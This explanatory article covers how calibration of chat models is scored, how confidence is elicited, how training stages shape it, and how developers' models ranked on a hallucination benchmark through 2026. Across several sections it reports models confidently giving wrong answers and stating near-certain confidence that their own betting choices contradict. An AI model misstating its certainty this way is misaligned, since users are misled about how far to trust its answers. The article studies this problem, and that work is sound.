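# Why calibration differs between AI model families, and which training choices explain it

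## What calibration means and how a chat model comes to state confidence

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write answers by predicting one small piece of text after another. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it puts its chance of being right at 70%.

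Chat models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for probabilities on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The size of this gap, and sometimes its direction, differs between developers' models. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some point to how evaluators measure confidence, others to one stage of training or another.

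### Scoring a model's confidence

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check every value of p, so evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and calculate the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

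Suppose a model answers ten questions at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and answers ten more at 60% confidence and gets six right. On the diagram, the 60% group is a point on the diagonal, at 60% across and 60% up, and the 90% group is a point well below the diagonal, at 90% across and 70% up.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

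ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here the first bin contributes 10/20 × |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.10 and the second 10/20 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0, so the ECE is 0.10. ECE doesn't show the direction of a gap, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. For these twenty answers, that is 75% − 65%, or ten percentage points.

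The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score needs no bins. In the 90% group, the seven right answers add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the three wrong ones add 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 2.50. In the 60% group, the six right answers add 0.16 each and the four wrong ones add 0.36 each, for a total of 2.40. Dividing the combined 4.90 by the twenty answers gives a Brier score of 0.245.

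The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. If the true chance of being right is t and the model reports q, the expected penalty is t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q², which is smallest at q = t. Because overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty, such rules are also candidates for training rewards.

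Calibration is different from both accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence is inaccurate but perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level, and is commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The twenty answers allow 13 × 7 = 91 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 of them and ties in 45. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 50.5/91, or about 0.55, which means this model's confidence barely separates its right answers from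 its wrong ones.

The three scores diverge when the confidence changes but the answers stay the same. Each row below uses the same thirteen right and seven wrong answers.

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers, 60% on ten (as above) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% on the first ten, 60% on the others | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
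| 75% on every right answer, 25% on every wrong one | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |

Replacing 90% with 70% fixes calibration completely but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence also has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of a hundred cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope. One of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give no information about which cardinal is more likely to be chosen. The last row, adapted from an example in *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), has the worst ECE in the table but perfect discrimination, since anyone who trusted the answers at 75% and dropped those at 25% would make no mistakes.

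Calibration is easily confused with discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that every benchmark should report calibration, using the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time, where the better one's confidence flags its errors. That advantage is mostly discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much discrimination matters in practice. The simulated model is well calibrated, is wrong 25% of the time, and has an AUROC of 0.71, within the 0.70 to 0.85 range the paper finds in published work on factual questions. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its right ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28% of them.

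ECE has a weakness when used to compare models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fall merely because accuracy rises.

### Five ways to read confidence

Every one of these scores needs a number for the model's confidence, and there is more than one place to get it.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and at each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in B. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens and usually take the geometric mean, so that an answer does not score low just for being long. Sampling confidence is the share of replies that agree when a researcher asks the same question,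 say, ten times with some randomness switched on. It requires no access to the model's internals. Stated confidence is the probability or percentage the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

Ordinary users mostly see hedging words such as "probably" or "if I recall correctly", and different readers assign different numbers to the same words. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people gave the sentence "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" ratings from 45 to 65 on a scale of 0 to 100. A model can also abstain, which means it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. This differs from a safety refusal, where the model declines because the request looks harmful. Abstention shows only whether the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

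These readings can differ widely for the same model on the same question. Suppose someone asks what year a small town was founded. Over ten attempts, the model might give one year six times and another year four times, for a sampling confidence of 60%. When asked how sure it is, it might write "95%". Its ordinary reply might give the year with no hedge at all, yet it might decline to answer when the prompt adds a penalty for mistakes.

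Part of the reason is that the readings measure different things. Token probability depends on an answer's exact wording and the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both settings, so it separated answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Sampling confidence measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten scores 100%.

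Stated confidence is an unusual measure because the percentage is itself generated text. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They then offered the same models a wager on the same questions, in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. Passing makes sense only if the chance of being right, p, is below two thirds, since only then is the expected score from answering, p − 2(1 − p), negative. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher. The stated number, the decision to pass, or both must therefore misrepresent the model's confidence, and the wager alone can't show which.

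The same experiment shows why a low ECE can mislead. On 842 questions, after recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 of sampling confidence, but it achieved this by staying close to the average accuracy. Sampling confidence had about twice the resolution (the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates easy cases from hard ones) and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models were small and came from a single series, so the exact ratio may not hold for larger ones.

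### The training that produces a chat model

A chat model goes through several stages of training, each adjusting the same network towards a different target. Most companies publish little about these stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data and intermediate versions for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the figures in this section come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

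Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. It lowers the network's cross-entropy on a huge body of text, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages and scientific papers, then on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant. The line between a base model and an assistant is a little blurred in practice, because the Olmo team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage.

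Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Other models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, generated many of the answers, so one developer's model can learn its manner of answering from another's.

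Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. People compare answers to the same request, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The pairs don't always come from someone judging them one by one. For Olmo 3 Think, the team built a set of 200,000 prompts and took the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same series.

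The next stage uses correctness rewards, and researchers often call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an automatic checker scores them. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not; for code, it runs tests. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Olmo 3 Think had about 105,000 prompts at this stage. Roughly a fifth were general chat prompts, for which another language model graded the answers between 0 and 1, so the rewards at this stage were not based purely on correctness.

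None of the rewards that Ettinger and colleagues describe scores a stated probability. When someone asks a model trained with these rewards how sure it is, it generates the reply the same way it generates any other sentence. The model learned how people write about certainty, and later training for other purposes changed its habits.

Not all developers follow this order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, with a final alignment stage after both. The RL-Zero variant of Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning.

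### What counts as a model family

A model family is the set of successive models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen. Models in the same family are not always built from the same base model. Olmo 3 Think, Olmo 3 Instruct and the RL-Zero variants do share a base model at a given size, so differences between them must come from later training. Gemini 3 Pro, however, is not a modification or fine-tune of any earlier model, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Later members of the Gemini 3 Pro family do build on it, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

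A model may also be grouped by name with its developer's other models even though another company pretrained it. The models that *Coopshift* (2026) compares include Nemotron-Cascade, which Nvidia trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute trained from Meta's Llama 3.1. A difference in calibration between two families, or between two versions within one family, can therefore come from any stage of training.

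## How far model families differ, and how the ranking changed from 2025 to 2026

The most detailed record of differences between model families comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for a wrong answer but nothing for admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published the first results in November 2025. At that time, Anthropic's Claude models guessed least when they didn't know the answer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that guessed most. By autumn 2026, the two companies had swapped positions in this ranking.

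### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Each question has one short, exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

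The prompt instructs models to give only the answer, but to make clear if they do not know it or need more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt includes no points system or confidence threshold for answering, so each model's threshold depends on its training.

A second language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance and then names two possible answers counts as not attempted, so an explicit enough hedge avoids the penalty.

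Two scores come out of these grades. If c answers are correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has an accuracy of 40%, a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 30/60, or 50%.

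Neither score measures calibration directly. Both also depend on how sure a model must be before it answers. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might have confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. If it answers whenever it is more than 20% sure, it gets 48% of all questions right and 32% wrong, for a hallucination rate of 62%. If it answers only when it is more than 80% sure, it gets 18% right and 2% wrong, and the rate drops to about 2%. Its net score is 16 in both cases, but it would be 25 if the model answered whenever it was more than 50% sure. That threshold gives the highest net score because an answer raises the score on average only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

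A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Every one of them attempted at least 42% of the questions. On a later leaderboard for the same questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

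### The ranking in November 2025

In the first results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had a rate of 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures, and Jackson and colleagues give 26%). Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were both at 48%, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at 64%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was at 81%, which means that when it failed to produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about four times out of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about 88%.

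The models ranked very differently on accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 led with 39% and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third, while Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 16%. Claude 4.1 Opus still had the best net score, 4.8, and only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 make the clearest comparison because they got the same share of questions right, about 39%. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 answered about 39 wrongly and GPT-5 about 49. Differences in knowledge therefore can't fully explain why some models guessed more often than others.

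Chance doesn't explain these differences either. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and the scores barely changed. Model size also explains little. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a hallucination rate of 51% and a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

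The test has some biases. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which could have favoured OpenAI's models, but GPT-5 still had one of the highest hallucination rates among the leading models. The model with the best net score varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

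### The reversal during 2026

The ranking had already changed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard before that release, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a net score of 33 and guessed far less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 and GPT-5.5 scored 20. xAI's Grok 4.20 now had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4.

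OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by contrast, was 18 points more accurate than GPT-5 but no less likely to guess. It had the highest accuracy, 57%, and subtracting its net score of 20 leaves 37 wrong answers per hundred questions, or about 86% of the 43 it did not get right.

Claude Fable 5 then took the lead with a net score of 40, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed mainly to its accuracy. By September, models from three companies had almost the same net score on the original questions, but with different accuracy and hallucination rates. The table takes these rates from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and, for Claude Fable 5.1, from Artificial Analysis (2026). The columns of wrong and other replies are calculated from those rates, so rounding can shift them by a point.

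| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Declined or partly right, per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |

When Argon answered, it was right about 87% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 74% for Fable 5.1, excluding partly right replies. But Argon gave 13 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Astra and 17 fewer than Fable 5.1. It may have been unable to produce those answers, or it may have been able to produce some of them but declined. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish the two because it doesn't make models guess after they decline.

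In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the 600 questions it had made public in 2025, along with questions so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the lowest hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, followed by its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. Carbon has the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

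Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, 68%. Its net score of 46 means that right answers outnumber wrong ones by 46 per hundred questions, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22 wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22 of the 32 questions it did not answer correctly, or 69%. Because both published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

The newest rates are for OpenAI's November 2026 models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second in accuracy to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the most accurate models still come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose recent models guess freely. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in the same week. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*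 (2026) lists gains over Carbon in office-type tasks, visual reasoning and coding.

| Developer | November 2025, original questions | September 2026, original questions | October and November 2026, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus 48% | Claude Fable 5.1 73% | Claude Fable 5.1 about 69% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) 81% | GPT-6 Astra 51% | GPT-6.2 Astra 59% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro about 88% | Gemini 4 Argon 15% | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% |

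Hallucination rates from the two versions are not strictly comparable. Argon's rate is 15% on the original questions and 4% on version 1.1, with the same model name and reasoning setting. The removal of easy questions can hardly explain this, because questions that a model gets right don't count toward its hallucination rate. The new and corrected questions probably matter more, unless Google changed the model between the two tests. The differences between versions also make the rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra weak evidence that OpenAI's models became more inclined to guess.

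Google and Anthropic had already swapped places on the original questions by September, so the swap does not depend on the new version. The 600 published questions are no longer in the test, so Google's lead on version 1.1 does not come from training on them.

Another reason for caution is that Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader for AA-Omniscience in August 2026, from a Google model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 at its launch in June, and the accuracy and hallucination rate published for it in September work out to about 43. Even if the new grader caused that difference, the effect is far too small to produce a gap like the one between 15% and 73%.

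Anthropic's results also include some answers from other models. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which passes requests flagged as a safety risk to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. The fallback models produced about 4% of the text across Artificial Analysis's full set of tests. When Fable 5 launched, the flagged requests were mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

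Which family ranks higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 68 and 22 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads by nine points if there is no penalty, but Carbon leads by eight if a wrong answer deducts as many points as a right answer adds. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would put the two almost level, at about 57 for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Carbon.

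### Rankings by stated confidence

AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answered. Stated confidence gives another view of the same families.

A 2026 study that put four models through 24,000 trials also found large gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best calibration, while Kimi K2 had an expected calibration error of 0.726 and was right only 23.3% of the time. If Kimi K2 was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence was about 96% (23.3% + 72.6%). Part of the contrast with Claude may come from accuracy, because a model that is right 23% of the time can be overconfident by up to 77 points on average, while one that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10.

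Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2025 and the best stated confidence of these four models. This is some evidence that the two results can have a common cause, but it comes from a single model.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this discrimination, but Claude models were an exception and improved from one generation to the next.

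In a study of six models on questions about authors' ages, stated confidence depended more on which model was answering than on the answer it gave, which suggests that the models differ in habit. If one model nearly always states 90% or 95% and another 60% or 70%, for example, a reader could identify the model from the number but would learn little about which of its answers to trust.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, could in principle extend these comparisons to the newest models, because models give a confidence score with every answer under its official prompt. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt for HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, but it reports only accuracy, overall and for the reasoning and knowledge halves. Accuracy sets only an upper limit on overconfidence. Claude Fable 5.1 got 59.1% of the older, larger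 set right, so its average confidence there could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 41 points.

These results rule out some simple explanations. A cause that affects all language models equally can't explain why Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy but hallucination rates 17 points apart. A fixed trait of each company can't explain the ranking either, because Google and Anthropic changed places in less than a year. Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score each put the models in a different order, so anyone explaining the differences has to specify which measure they mean and whether the explanation also applies to the confidence percentages that models output.

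## The case that much of the difference comes from how calibration is measured

Much of the apparent effect of training on calibration may come from measurement. A calibration score depends on how sure a model is, how often it is right, how hard the questions are and how the evaluator asks for confidence. Two models that express confidence in the same way can therefore get very different scores.

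### One habit, two scores

Yang and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument, and they start from a very simple case. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of its answers right. All its answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is the distance between q and a. If the model is overconfident, so that a is below q, then

ECE = q − a

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

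With q fixed, each additional point of accuracy lowers the ECE by one point. The Brier score also falls as accuracy rises if q is above 0.5.

Two models that express the same confidence can get different ECE and Brier scores because one is more accurate. If both state 90% for every answer, a model that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17, while one that is right 50% of the time has an ECE of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.41.

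The effect persists when confidence varies between answers, as it does in real models. Suppose two models average 95% confidence on their right answers and 85% on their wrong ones, and are overconfident in every bin. If one is 80% accurate and the other 50%, their ECEs are 0.13 and 0.40.

ECE is still a valid measure. The less accurate model is more overconfident, and someone who relies on its 90% confidence will be misled more often. But a lower ECE is not good evidence that one developer trained its model to assign confidence better than another did.

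A model's accuracy can strongly affect its ECE. Ghosh and Panday's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.726 for Kimi K2 and only 0.185 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini's average confidence was higher, at 99.5% against 95.7%. Gemini was right 80.9% of the time and Kimi K2 23.3%. If Kimi K2 had kept its confidence and matched Gemini's accuracy, its ECE would have been about 0.957 − 0.809 = 0.148, better than Gemini's. So of the 72.4 points between Kimi K2's confidence and its accuracy, 57.6 come from its lower accuracy compared with Gemini, and the other 14.8 come from near-certainty, which Gemini shares.

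Kimi K2 does report high confidence regardless of its accuracy. Across four sets of questions, its accuracy ranged from 4% to 44%, but its average confidence stayed between 92% and 98%. The low accuracy is more doubtful. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings to a passage, Kimi K2 scored 6.6%, though random guessing would get about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the grading missed many of its right answers.

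Ghosh and Panday compare their results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. But any group of models with similar, nearly constant confidence would produce the same pattern.

### Holding accuracy equal

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare two models fairly.

- **Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which in their experiments was typically 78% of them.
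- **Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker one's. For the two models that always state 90%, each right answer from the stronger one counts 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times and each wrong answer 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times. Its ECE becomes 0.40, the same as the other model's.
- **Candidate-aligned** comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, one from each model.

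They applied these methods to open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 series and OpenAI's GPT-OSS series, using five sets of questions. Some pairs were a small and a larger model from the same series. Others were the same model with reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort.

Before any correction, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so models with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger lead in calibration. In the most affected settings, the corrections reversed the calibration ranking in 53% of the size comparisons and 65% of the reasoning comparisons.

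For example, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206 for stated confidence, and the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.328. Reweighting the results to match the smaller model's accuracy raised the larger model's ECE to 0.400. On the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.276 and 0.270.

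Those percentages are maximums, though. Of all 720 comparisons, 265 (37%) reversed, and only 122 (17%) did so in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions. Some advantages shrank without reversing. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, Llama 3.1 70B led Llama 3.1 8B by 0.29 before correction and by 0.15 to 0.17 after correction with the first two methods.

Reweighting also has a flaw that can create reversals. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 50% of the time and always states 50%. Reweighting the first to 50% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30, while the second stays at zero. The method assumes that a model's confidence on right and wrong answers would stay the same if it were wrong more often, but a well-calibrated model would lower its confidence. Some of the reversals may therefore arise because reweighting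 penalises large models for confidence that suited their actual accuracy.

Matching accuracy can also hide a real gap. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared seven open models in English and 16 African languages, using translations of the same questions. The AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, the gap almost disappeared, because token probability was also a poor guide to correctness on those questions. When Grimbly instead matched questions by difficulty, measured by how often other models got the English version wrong, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. The models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the remaining gap could reflect less reliable confidence or questions that were harder to read. The same problem arises between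 model families when matching accuracy means comparing one model's hard questions with another's ordinary ones.

### Hard tests and easy tests

The difficulty of the questions affects measured calibration because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance, found this in the eleven models they tested. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions and school reading tests. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

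The team built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Given an American's current age, a model guesses the age at which that person will die, then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual chance. The models averaged 34.2% confidence for the one-year margin, where the actual chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

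*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a leading model on very hard problems, 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model put its chance of solving each one at 62% on average, and it solved nine. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it was much better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances.

The test used can change which model family looks better calibrated, even when the models are equally accurate. Michael and colleagues' results for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show this.

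| Test | Model | Right | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | o3 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 |
| True-or-false trivia | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 99% | 0.15 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | o3 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |

Each model's confidence was nearly the same on the two tests. Gemini's near-certainty was too high for its accuracy on the trivia but almost exactly matched its accuracy on the puzzles. o3's caution helped its calibration on the trivia and hurt it on the puzzles. The puzzle set had only 86 questions, but Gemini was about 16 points more confident than o3 on both tests, and accuracy can't explain that gap.

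Models also differ widely when difficulty is the same for all of them. On LifeEval, ten of the eleven had an actual chance of being right of 53% to 55%, but their average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3, both Anthropic models. In another test, models only rated their confidence in answers supplied to them, 52% of which were right. Average confidence was 54% for o3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

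The prompt in that last test was the same for every model, but it told each one that the answer was its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that this can raise confidence. Large differences between models remain when difficulty is equal, but they don't divide neatly by developer.

### How the evaluator asks

How confidence is measured can also change how models rank on calibration. Three of the models Yang and colleagues tested, from different families, each scored 60% on the same TriviaQA questions. Besides stated and sampling confidence, the researchers measured P(True), the probability a model gives the token "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false.

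| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, sampling confidence | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | **0.250** | 0.128 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.338 | **0.074** | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.299 | 0.194 | **0.250** |

Each model is the best calibrated by one of the three measures. Since accuracy is the same, the differences between the models are real, but which family is best calibrated here depends on the measure.

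Asking models for their confidence without asking for an answer can shrink the calibration gap between families. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, using science questions from high-school to expert level. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can get right. It gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. The figures below are averages over nine subject tests, recalculated from the individual results because the paper's table swaps the averages of Claude and GPT-4o.

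| Model | ECE, answer and confidence together | ECE, answer-free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.132 |

The gap between the best and worst model falls from ten points to about one. Grouping the questions doesn't explain this, because Claude's ECE was 0.387 when the models answered the ten questions and estimated their score in the same prompt.

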